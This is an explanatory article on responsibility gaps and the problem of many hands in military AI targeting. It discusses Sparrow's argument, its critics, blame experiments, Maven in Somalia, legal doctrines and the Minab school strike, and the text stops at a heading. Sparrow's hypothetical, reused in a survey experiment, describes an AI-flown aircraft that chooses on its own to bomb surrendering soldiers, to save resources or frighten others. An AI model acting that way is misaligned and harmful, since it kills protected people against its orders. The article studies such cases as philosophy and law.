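# The problem of many hands and responsibility gaps in military AI

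## How responsibility is spread across the people behind a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find and rank targets, and in some weapons to attack them. When such an attack kills the wrong people, two problems can make it hard to say who should answer for it. The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome that many people contributed to. A responsibility gap occurs when someone ought to answer for a harm caused with an autonomous system, but it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. The problem of many hands arose in government offices long before targeting software existed. Philosophers began discussing the responsibility gap in 2004, in connection with machines that learn. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow used the same concern to argue against autonomous weapons, on the grounds that no one can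 fairly be blamed for what they do.

Which difficulty arises depends a good deal on the kind of system. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), an article from the US Naval Academy, treats such weapons as still largely speculative, though increasingly plausible. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but leaves a person to decide whether to attack. These systems date back to the 1970s, when they ran on intricate decision trees (*Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). Their AI successors are now speeding up American targeting in the war against Iran, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026).

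In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two kinds of system by what they do, how they affect the decision to use force and how much of the targeting process they cover. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) point out that autonomous weapons have drawn most of the debate. With decision support, a person has always approved the attack, but whether that person knew enough to deserve the blame depends on what everyone involved earlier did.

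### The people in the chain

The targeting chain is the people and systems between the first entry of a target in a database and the attack on it. A training guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff describes targeting as a cycle of six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons and forces, the commander's decision, the mission itself, and assessment of the result. In an invented example, a navy stopped using a building beside a port as a depot and a clinic moved in, but the database still lists the building as a depot.

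In the United States, the Defense Intelligence Agency keeps the database of potential targets. Each entry has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and military agencies and commands must keep the intelligence under their numbers current, according to *Old intelligence and AI?*, an article carried by Newswav. Their analysts decide how to label a building and when to review it. They can check how old their evidence is, but they may not know that anyone plans to attack the building this month. An outdated label led to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, according to the preliminary US inquiry that Just Security describes. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports at least 157 deaths. A US military manual quoted in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) had already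 warned that careless target development can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

Developers write the software that reads the entry. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It generates targets by cross-referencing open sources with closed ones, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases, then matches munitions to the targets and assesses the damage afterwards (Defense One, 2026). Developers choose the models and much of what appears on the screen. They know how the software performed on their test data, but they will probably never hear of the depot.

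Integrators work between developers and users, fitting the software into an existing organisation. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) includes project managers, systems engineers, human-factors experts and lawyers in this group. Integrators decide how the software's output is used alongside other intelligence and how users learn to interpret it. To do this, they need to understand both developers with little or no experience of military affairs and users with little or no technical training, two groups that often do not understand each other. The article concerns decisions to go to war, which are rarer and less rehearsed than decisions about single targets. Some of the difficulties it describes will therefore be milder on the battlefield, but someone still has to do the integrators' job there. In the clinic case, an integrator is the person most likely to notice that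 the date of the last inspection is lost when a record moves from the database to the operator's map.

In *Integrators at War*, an earlier version of the same article, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) observe that after a failure people commonly blame "design faults" or "user error", which places responsibility on the developer or the operator and overlooks the integrators. Integrators also often have less power than the people they serve. A general or a minister can overrule them, or dismiss them if they are outside consultants, and Müller and colleagues fear that integrators therefore learn to keep quiet about risks. Their example of missing integration is the group chat in which senior US officials discussed an imminent operation in Yemen over Signal, a public messaging app. An official added a journalist to the chat because a phone had stored the journalist's number under the wrong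 name. The encryption worked, but no one had asked whether an ordinary phone was suitable for the conversation.

Procurers decide what the military buys and what it demands of the supplier. They know the requirements and the budget, and anything the requirements omit will probably be missing from the finished system. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes simulations that defence consultants use to test tactics and that indirectly shape procurement. These simulations contain no civilians, so an officer who later has to spare civilians may be working with tools that nobody chose for that purpose.

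Testers measure how the system performs before it enters service, and legal reviewers decide whether the military may use it. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that have joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Müller and colleagues think the duty arguably extends to AI systems that inform decisions to go to war, but doubt that a reviewer can settle the question, because no one can fully predict how such a system will behave. Reviewers also judge the system in general, rather than any particular use of it.

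At the end of the chain, a commander sets the objectives and approves the attack, and operators work the system. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from Palantir's own claims about growth. It also notes that the interface lets users check labels that AI models have assigned. The commander knows what the attack is for and how much risk to civilians is acceptable, and the operator knows what the screen shows, but neither has been to the port.

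Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, draws on the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof's work to argue that even in targeting without autonomous systems, no single person has full control at any point. AI adds more contributors, each with a plausible defence. The designer can say they only built an early framework, the tester that the system met every requirement, and management that it relied on expert advice, while the operator can blame the machine. Longo warns that the blame then tends to fall on the operator, who was nearest.

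### Judging one person among many

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argued that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. He rejected the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the group as a whole, because he thought both distort what responsibility means. He argued that we can still judge individuals within an organisation by what they caused and whether they acted voluntarily.

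In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) holds a person responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Applying this test mostly means rejecting bad excuses. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because it would also excuse every possible replacement, leaving no one responsible. Ignorance is no excuse when it is deliberate or negligent. A senior official cannot plead ignorance of a particular blunder if they should have known that blunders of that kind were probable. "I had no choice" usually means that the official disliked the options, so the question is which options were really open. Thompson also asks for precision about the outcome, because it may be impossible to say who caused "the deaths at the clinic" but possible to say who left the entry unreviewed for years.

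Investigators can use the test to assign more responsibility than an organisation's complexity might suggest, but Thompson concedes that it has limits. After a disaster, they can find everyone who made a mistake and give each a fair share of blame, yet the harm can still be far larger than all the shares together. To address this gap, he proposes overseers with a specific duty to find and correct structural faults in the organisation.

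Invented numbers show how such a remainder comes about. Suppose a wrong entry, like the one for the clinic, must pass four checks before an attack, by an analyst, an operator, a legal adviser and the commander. Each check catches 80% of wrong entries and misses 20%. If the checks are independent, the chance that all four miss the same entry is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016,

or 1.6 in every 1,000 wrong entries. Now suppose all four people rely on the same outdated database. An error that looks right to the analyst may look right to everyone after the analyst, for the same reason. In the worst case the last three checks add nothing and 200 in 1,000 get through, 125 times as many. A fifth check against the same database would not help either, whereas moving two of the four checks to a second, unrelated source would bring the worst case down to 0.2 × 0.2, or 40 in 1,000.

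Each checker still misses one wrong entry in five in the second case, as in the first, and none has made more than an ordinary mistake. All four are causes of the attack by Thompson's first criterion, since any of them could have stopped it. By his second, each has a fair claim to be at least partly excused, because a competent officer trusts the official database. That claim is much weaker for anyone who knew, or should have known, that the four checks were effectively one. This may be the commander who set the procedure or the integrator who connected the screens.

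### When no one had control

In the clinic example, the blame is spread across too many people, each of whom deserves only a little. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes a case in which there may be nobody to blame. He starts from the premise that we can fairly hold people responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives on the basis of those facts. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who had control. It specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who switches the machine on accepts responsibility for the result. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

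Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine keeps learning, because its rules change after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that records images of the ground it crosses and how hard the crossing was, then uses these records to choose its route. The vehicle falls into a hole, although the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on data it gathered on Mars. Errors are also part of how a system learns by trial and error, so they no longer show that somebody built it badly. Matthias's responsibility gap consists of the cases in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to assume responsibility for them.

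Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that learn in the field. If engineers stop a targeting model from learning before deployment, the Mars vehicle example fits less well, because they can at least test the version soldiers will use. But Matthias also argues that no one can inspect a neural network and read off what it has or hasn't learned, which still applies to a model that has stopped learning. He accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible if it sells a learning machine without properly warning of its dangers. People could then be blamed for deciding to supply or use the machine at all. Matthias thought it unrealistic for society to give up such machines, but some states are proposing to do so for weapons.

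Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use a precise test to distinguish diffusion of responsibility from a responsibility gap. A person is responsible for a bad outcome if they could have prevented it whatever everyone else did. Suppose the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. If both do, each could have saved the fish alone, so both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion, and it is a small case of the problem of many hands. The four checkers are in the same position, since each had a veto. Now suppose a condemned prisoner lives only if a clemency board and a governor both support him, and both refuse. Neither could have saved him alone, so neither is responsible by this test, which leaves a responsibility gap.

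That story involves no machine, and the same gap would arise if two officers, each able to order a strike alone, both ordered it. The gap arises because the strict test counts an act as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Thompson's version closes this gap by counting an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present, so both officers' orders count. It does not close Matthias's gap, which comes from a lack of knowledge and control.

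### Blame, guilt, liability and explanation

So far the question has been who deserves moral blame. Criminal guilt is narrower, because a court must find that a specific person committed a defined offence, usually with a particular state of mind. Under the international law of state responsibility, a state must answer for unlawful acts attributable to it and repair the harm they cause, even if no individual is guilty. A person or government can also owe an explanation without having done anything wrong.

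Responsibility can be missing in one sense but not in another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), as summarised by Longo, distinguish four responsibility gaps. In a culpability gap, no human can legitimately be blamed. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain to others why a decision came out as it did, and in a public accountability gap, citizens get no explanation from their institutions. In an active responsibility gap, no one is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent future harm.

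*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* goes further and argues that separating the kinds of accountability removes the problem. The firm that designed a weapon might compensate the victims, the commander might lose a promotion, and someone else might face criminal liability. On this view, a distribution is fair if people would accept it without knowing whether they would be the executive or the young lieutenant. This is a good account of who should bear the burdens, but it is less convincing about blame, because an institution cannot make a person culpable by assigning them a share. People who think the victims are owed a culprit will therefore still see a gap.

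Quite possibly, no one committed a crime in the attack on the clinic, since everyone believed they were attacking a depot. The state may still owe reparation if the attack was unlawful, and an investigator with access to the records could quickly explain how it happened. If the model is opaque, however, a commander who dismissed a warning can be clearly to blame and still be unable to explain why the software put the clinic at the top of the list.

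## Sparrow's argument that no one can fairly be blamed

Matthias doubted that society would give up machines for which nobody could answer. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argued that armies, at least, must do so. His argument has six steps:

1. People fight a war justly only if someone can answer for each death they cause in it.
2. A truly autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, for reasons that its makers and users did not fix and cannot fully predict.
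3. It is unfair to hold the programmers responsible for such a choice.
4. It is unfair to hold the commander responsible for it.
5. It makes no sense to hold the weapon responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, flown by an AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. He rules out a targeting error or a confused order. The AI had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial when an AI does it.

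Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He argues that we treat our enemies like vermin if nobody has to answer for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also argues on practical grounds that courts cannot prosecute war crimes without identifiable culprits, and that wars would become much worse without such prosecutions. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically cause such deaths. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody who uses them takes responsibility for deciding who dies.

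The programmers would be at fault if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. A system that learns from experience will also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

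Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow thinks this is fair only if the weapon's autonomy amounts to little more than unreliability. Armies want these weapons because they expect them to choose targets well, and a commander who leaves that choice to the weapon does not control the choice.

We could imprison or destroy the machine, but Sparrow counts this as punishment only if the machine suffers. Its suffering would have to matter to us so much that, if the machine turned out to be innocent, we would feel we had seriously wronged it. A machine like that would be a moral person, and we would have to mourn its death in battle as we mourn a soldier's, which would remove the main reason for building it.

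Sparrow uses child soldiers to show that something can make choices without being responsible for them. Children make choices that their commanders do not control, but they do not understand those choices well enough to deserve punishment. Unpredictability is not the main problem, since a child sent to kill someone may be more reliable than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons, like child soldiers, to fall between tools and moral agents for the foreseeable future.

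Sparrow's argument covers few weapons. He concedes that existing "fire and forget" weapons, such as cruise missiles, raise no ethical questions that other long-range weapons don't. Champagne and Tonkens (2013) point out in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that the weapon Sparrow has in mind must be sophisticated enough to choose its own ends, yet unable to feel pain or pleasure.

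Sparrow saw a version of the problem even in systems that leave the final decision to a person. Researchers were working on cockpit software that would interpret radar data and show the pilot icons marking each object as friend or foe. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong. Something similar may have happened near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The commander made the decision, but might not have known about the vehicle without the software. Two men died. A third, Barakat, lost an arm and said they had been driving home from work. The US military rejected his claim of harm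 and never released the results of a second review.

### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Torben Swoboda replied in 2018 that programmers keep more control than Sparrow allows. They determine when and how a weapon learns, and they can predict its general behaviour even when they cannot predict a particular act, just as chess programmers cannot predict their program's next move but know that it will try to win. Sparrow could answer that programmers who know a weapon will misjudge one case in a thousand are responsible for accepting that rate, but not for any particular killing, especially if they disclosed the rate to the army. That answer works better for ordinary mistakes than for his own example, in which a weapon bombs prisoners to frighten onlookers. That kind of atrocity is foreseeable, and programmers who did nothing to rule it out look negligent by Thompson's test.

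Johannes Himmelreich (2019) disputed Sparrow's premise that the commander cannot fairly be blamed. He argued that superiors can be responsible because they are in command, and that a commander can control whether harm occurs without controlling every step that leads to it. Heads of hierarchical groups are constantly in this position, since their subordinates also make their own choices. Sparrow's best answer is probably that a human subordinate who commits a crime bears the main share of the blame, and the superior bears a further share for ordering or tolerating it. If a robot commits the same act, no one is there to bear the main share, so either the commander must bear all the blame or some of it falls on no one.

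Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the comparison with child soldiers. They argue that the killings by children whom the Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed in central Africa are clearly the responsibility of its leader, Joseph Kony, and those of his lieutenants who were old enough to know better. In their view, giving a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it is negligent, like giving a learner driver the keys and staying at home. They say the same of a commander or politician who sends out a robot that is not quite fit for the job.

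Sparrow could respond that the robot may be fit for the job. Everyone knows that children make bad soldiers, but an army might have tested its weapon thoroughly and found it more careful than its own troops. Deploying it would then not be negligent, and no one would be to blame for the occasional atrocity. Simpson and Müller accept that there can be deaths for which no one is to blame in such a case, and argue that these deaths can be permissible.

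Michael Robillard (2018) thought Sparrow's puzzle incoherent because it supposes a weapon that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. He argued that either the machine is a real agent and can be responsible, or it carries out decisions made by the people who designed and built it, and they are responsible. Sparrow's child soldiers are a counterexample, since children make genuine decisions without being fully responsible for them. Robillard's second description seems right for present-day software, and Sparrow's concession about existing weapons supports it. But a responsibility gap can remain even if the machine decides nothing. Matthias's argument requires only a machine whose learned rules nobody wrote or could check, and a targeting model can fit that description.

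### Whether every death needs a culprit

Engineers build a bridge to an agreed standard of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys the bridge, people may die without anyone being at fault, because building it to withstand such a flood would have been wasteful. For a drug, the standard is a rate of side effects. An antimalarial might be acceptable if no more than 1 patient in 1,000 hallucinates.

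They propose the same arrangement for weapons. A regulator sets the standard, engineers build to it and commanders respect the conditions of use, and any of them who falls short is to blame for the deaths that result. If they all do their jobs and the weapon still attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants, nobody is to blame. Using the weapon may still be permissible if civilians are at less risk than they would be from an all-human army and the risk is as low as the technology allows.

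Civilians never agreed to this risk, however, and the soldiers whom the robots replace get most of the benefit. To show why this need not be unfair, Simpson and Müller adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so we should expect 40 deaths. One policy cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. The expected deaths fall to 1 + 10 = 11, but the million have a fair complaint, because their risk is now five times as high. Another policy removes the risk entirely for 10 million people and halves it, to 1 in a million, for the other 10 million. That gives 10 expected deaths, and everyone is safer than before. A sufficiently accurate autonomous weapon would resemble the second policy, because it would remove the soldiers' risk and reduce the civilians' risk.

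This is a good answer for malfunctions, but in Sparrow's example the weapon was not malfunctioning when it bombed the surrendering soldiers. He could also say that a widow who asks why the weapon killed her husband will be told only a failure rate. Simpson and Müller expect such killings to seem less disrespectful once robots are familiar, and point out that few people now think artillery disrespectful. But a person chose where the artillery should fire, and Sparrow is looking for someone who made that kind of choice.

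Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but they think a president or general could volunteer. That person would sign a "blank check" before the weapons were used, accepting any blame, punishment or praise for what the weapons did. Signing would be a condition of holding the office, much as a ship's captain accepts blame for officers whose actions the captain did not cause. Champagne and Tonkens argue that this is not scapegoating, because the signatory consents. The risk of being punished for an atrocity would also give the signatory a strong reason to check the weapons first. If nobody is willing to sign, the weapons should not be deployed.

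Sparrow's complaint that the officer is treated unfairly is much weaker once the officer has agreed. He can still say that agreeing to take the punishment does not make a person guilty. If a father volunteers to go to prison for his son's crime, the victim's family will not think that the right person is in prison. Champagne and Tonkens anticipate this kind of objection and reply that we can drop the requirement that the person blamed caused the act. That seems to give up too much if the aim is to satisfy Sparrow's first premise, which is about who really was responsible. But a general who signs without looking into the risks is culpable in the ordinary way, for recklessness, and the signature makes the recklessness much easier to prove.

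*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* argues for letting institutions distribute accountability, partly because individuals often cannot do what a purely personal standard would ask of them. In its example, a drone working with a human team clears a room and, in a split second, classifies someone inside as a combatant and kills them. The commander can neither read the drone's sensor data nor intervene in time, and it would be unreasonable to demand either. The paper therefore extends responsibility to the contractors, the officials who chose the training and doctrine, and the politicians who decided on the war. Sparrow could accept all of this as a scheme for sanctions and still ask who decided that this person should die. Under the scheme, the dead person's family can at least learn who approved the drone and under what rules, which is more than Sparrow's claim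 that no one can fairly be blamed would lead them to expect.

### Fewer deaths, and the record in Somalia

Some supporters of autonomous weapons, such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin, think the number of victims matters more than finding a culprit. They say armies should use the weapons if they kill fewer people than soldiers would. Sparrow calls responsibility a necessary condition of fighting justly, so for him no number of lives saved can make up for its absence. This is hard to accept if the number is large. Civilians would have good reason to prefer a 1% risk of being killed with no one to blame to a 2% risk with someone to blame. Sparrow's practical argument is more convincing here, because an army that never has to answer for its weapons may become careless with them, and the weapons could then stop saving lives.

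Public opinion of autonomous weapons also seems to depend on error rates. *Algorithmic Aversion?* found in a US survey experiment that attitudes to these weapons depend significantly on how error-prone people believe they are compared with weapons under human control. PRC Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Both experiments measured support for the weapons rather than blame.

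The evidence on whether AI reduces civilian deaths is thin. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) reports that one member of the Maven team believes ten civilians killed by a US drone strike in Kabul would have lived if the military had used AI to analyse its drone feeds sooner. The most direct attempt to examine the record is an analysis of Somalia that Shabibi published in November 2026 with The Intercept and Airwars, an organisation that monitors civilian harm. The analysis concerns decision support, since Maven's software only detected people and vehicles in drone footage.

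The design is a simple before-and-after comparison of alleged US strikes, divided at December 2017, when Maven reached Somalia. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

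Most of the increase in deaths goes with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect the rise in deaths per strike from 0.39 to 0.52.

The comparison does not show that Maven caused the deaths. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and there is no comparison with a similar country that did not get the software. Kraus adds that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and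 disconnected it. Even after they began to find it helpful, more than half of its detections were wrong. Some of the strikes in the second period may therefore have been made without any help from AI, and the performance of such poor software is weak evidence about what later systems can do. The comparison does give a reason to doubt that AI made targeting safer there. It also shows how better targeting could increase the death toll. If software halves the number of civilians killed per strike and the army carries out three times as many strikes, 50% more civilians die.

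### Whom people blame

Sparrow wrote that we "typically baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible machine. The philosopher John Danaher was less confident that people would accept having no one to blame. He argued in 2016 that when something causes harm, people want to find and punish a culprit, and that if no one deserves punishment, there is a "retribution gap". As Kneer and Christen (2023) explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, he feared that people would then blame someone who did not deserve it, or that manufacturers and users would encourage them to blame the robot. Over time, frustrated victims might lose trust in the law.

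Kneer and Christen based an experiment on Sparrow's aircraft example. They recruited 398 people online and kept 307 after checks on attention and language: 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. Participants read about a General Smith, who sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. The pilot is an experienced human called Woods in one version and an AI called EMEX2 in the other. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

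*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports that people thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but its average rating for moral responsibility was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to it in Japan. In all three countries, people held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human pilot, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings for the pilot (human or AI) and the general, the result hardly differed between the two versions. People seem to have shifted part of the pilot's blame to the general and left a good deal of it with the AI.

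Participants' ratings of the general fit Himmelreich's view that command is enough for responsibility, but they don't prove that the participants were right. The study used a single story, and all three countries are rich democracies. Kneer and Christen also cite work by Feier and colleagues, however, in which superiors escaped punishment more easily when they delegated a task to a machine than to a person. People may rate a general as responsible without being willing to punish the general.

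Experiments outside war suggest that developers would get a share of the blame too. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people blamed the developer more when an AI system had led to a patient's death. Their feelings about the system itself did not depend on whether it could explain its decisions. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) examines what happens to the machine's share of fault when nobody can collect damages for it. Its mock jurors divide fault in civil cases involving generative AI, first with the AI among the parties they can blame and then without it. The paper calls the movement of fault to other parties "blame leakage" and connects it with the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for the excessive responsibility placed on the nearest human operator. Since a court martial could try General Smith but not EMEX2, it would face the same problem.

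In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) argues that when a robot has caused harm and no one is clearly to blame, retributive intuitions give no one a reason to name a culprit and cannot justify punishment. He argues that people should take responsibility for these intuitions, much as they might for an implicit bias. Danaher, who thinks that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, would regard losing those intuitions as another drawback. Even on Kraaijeveld's view, Barakat could ask for the results of the second review.

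## How the law assigns responsibility, tested on the Minab school strike

Someone in Barakat's position could turn to the law in four ways. Prosecutors could charge the people who planned or carried out the attack, and they could also charge the commanders above them. A government could demand reparation from the state whose forces attacked. The victims could sue the companies that supplied the equipment.

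### War crimes

An attack can break international humanitarian law without anyone having committed a war crime, as Rona points out in *The Iranian School Strike* (2026). The law requires attackers to aim only at military targets and to do everything feasible to check that a target is military. Forces that skip the check break the law, but a court can convict an individual of a war crime only if that person also had a guilty state of mind.

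Lawyers disagree about what that state of mind must be. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Its general rule requires intent and knowledge. For a consequence, this means the person must at least be aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* concludes that even gross negligence is not enough. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a broader view in 2003, when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. It held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes attacking them recklessly, but not merely negligently. A reckless attacker knows there is a serious risk that the targets are civilians and attacks anyway. An article in Lawfare likewise says that individuals who acted recklessly enough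 in the Minab strike may be guilty of a war crime.

The disagreement matters a great deal for AI. An officer may know that targeting software makes mistakes without knowing that this particular target is one of them. Suppose that 1 in 200 buildings on a target list has become civilian since anyone last checked. The risk for each building is 0.5%, which an officer might call acceptable. If the officer approves 1,000 such targets and the errors are independent, we should expect five wrong ones, and the chance of at least one is

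1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99.3%.

The officer can then be almost certain of attacking a civilian building without knowing which one it will be. Courts usually judge one attack at a time, so a prosecutor would struggle to use that near-certainty to prove knowledge about a particular school. *The conduct of hostilities attack effects and criminal accountability* explains that the Rome Statute almost always defines these crimes by what the attacker did. The results of an attack, including the number of deaths, are therefore evidence about the decision to attack, but rarely conclusive.

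### Command responsibility

A military commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes if the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a lower standard than intent. Civilian superiors must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Just Security applies something like the civilian test to the commanders in the Minab case, which makes command responsibility look narrower than it is.

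Command responsibility still depends on a subordinate's crime. Sparrow's aircraft is not a person and cannot commit a crime, so its commander had no crime to prevent. A general who sends out a weapon knowing that it will attack civilians is directly guilty, and prosecutors don't need the doctrine. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes adapting command responsibility and accessory liability to AI, whose ability to learn makes its behaviour unpredictable. One way would be to treat a machine's unlawful attack as if a subordinate had committed it. That would close the gap, but a commander could then be convicted of a war crime for negligence in using a robot, even though equal negligence in using artillery would not be a war crime.

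### State responsibility

Autonomy makes the least difference to state responsibility. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, to which the United States is a party, a state is responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces. Deploying an autonomous weapon is such an act, so the state cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that the machine chose the target.

Responsibility still requires an unlawful act, and states disagree about whether an honest mistake counts as one. According to Just Security, the target must actually be a military one, but the United States considers an attack lawful if the attackers reasonably and in good faith believed it was. Finding a court is harder still, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented, and national courts generally give foreign states immunity for what their armed forces do in war.

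Victims therefore depend largely on diplomacy. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Iran would find it harder to bring such a case today, because the 1955 treaty on which it has often based its suits against the United States at the court ended in 2019.

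### Suits against manufacturers

Relatives of the airliner's passengers also sued the American government and companies that had helped build Aegis, the ship's air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. Congress had kept the government's immunity for the military's combat activities in wartime, and the court reasoned that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people under attack. The court extended this protection to the contractors.

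American contractors have another defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned because he could not open his helicopter's escape hatch. A supplier is not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about but the government did not. This defence may fit learning software badly, because it is harder for a supplier to show that the government approved the rules a model learned if nobody specified them. Even if this defence failed, victims of an attack would still have to overcome *Koohi*, which does not depend on specifications.

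### What happened at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, the school building was fenced off from the base and given its own entrances, a sports field and brightly painted walls. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says this tool was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on staff typing in data by hand. Its automated replacement is years late.

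Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, used the old entry to create coordinates for the attack. Its officers may have had some warning that the entry was out of date. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who say that warnings in the databases described intelligence about potential Iranian targets as severely out of date. Two of the sources say senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they were rushing to supply targets at the start of the war. The Decoder could not establish whether anyone had asked for target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target.

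Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already cut another safeguard, an office set up to protect civilians. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, said the cuts stopped its work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that forces must not attack.

American missiles hit the school on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Teachers had heard about bombs falling on Tehran and were already calling parents to collect their children. A UN fact-finding mission counted two cruise missiles and 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Just Security had earlier described three strikes. The number matters because someone may have had a chance to call off the later missiles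 if they arrived some time apart.

### The UN mission and the Pentagon inquiry

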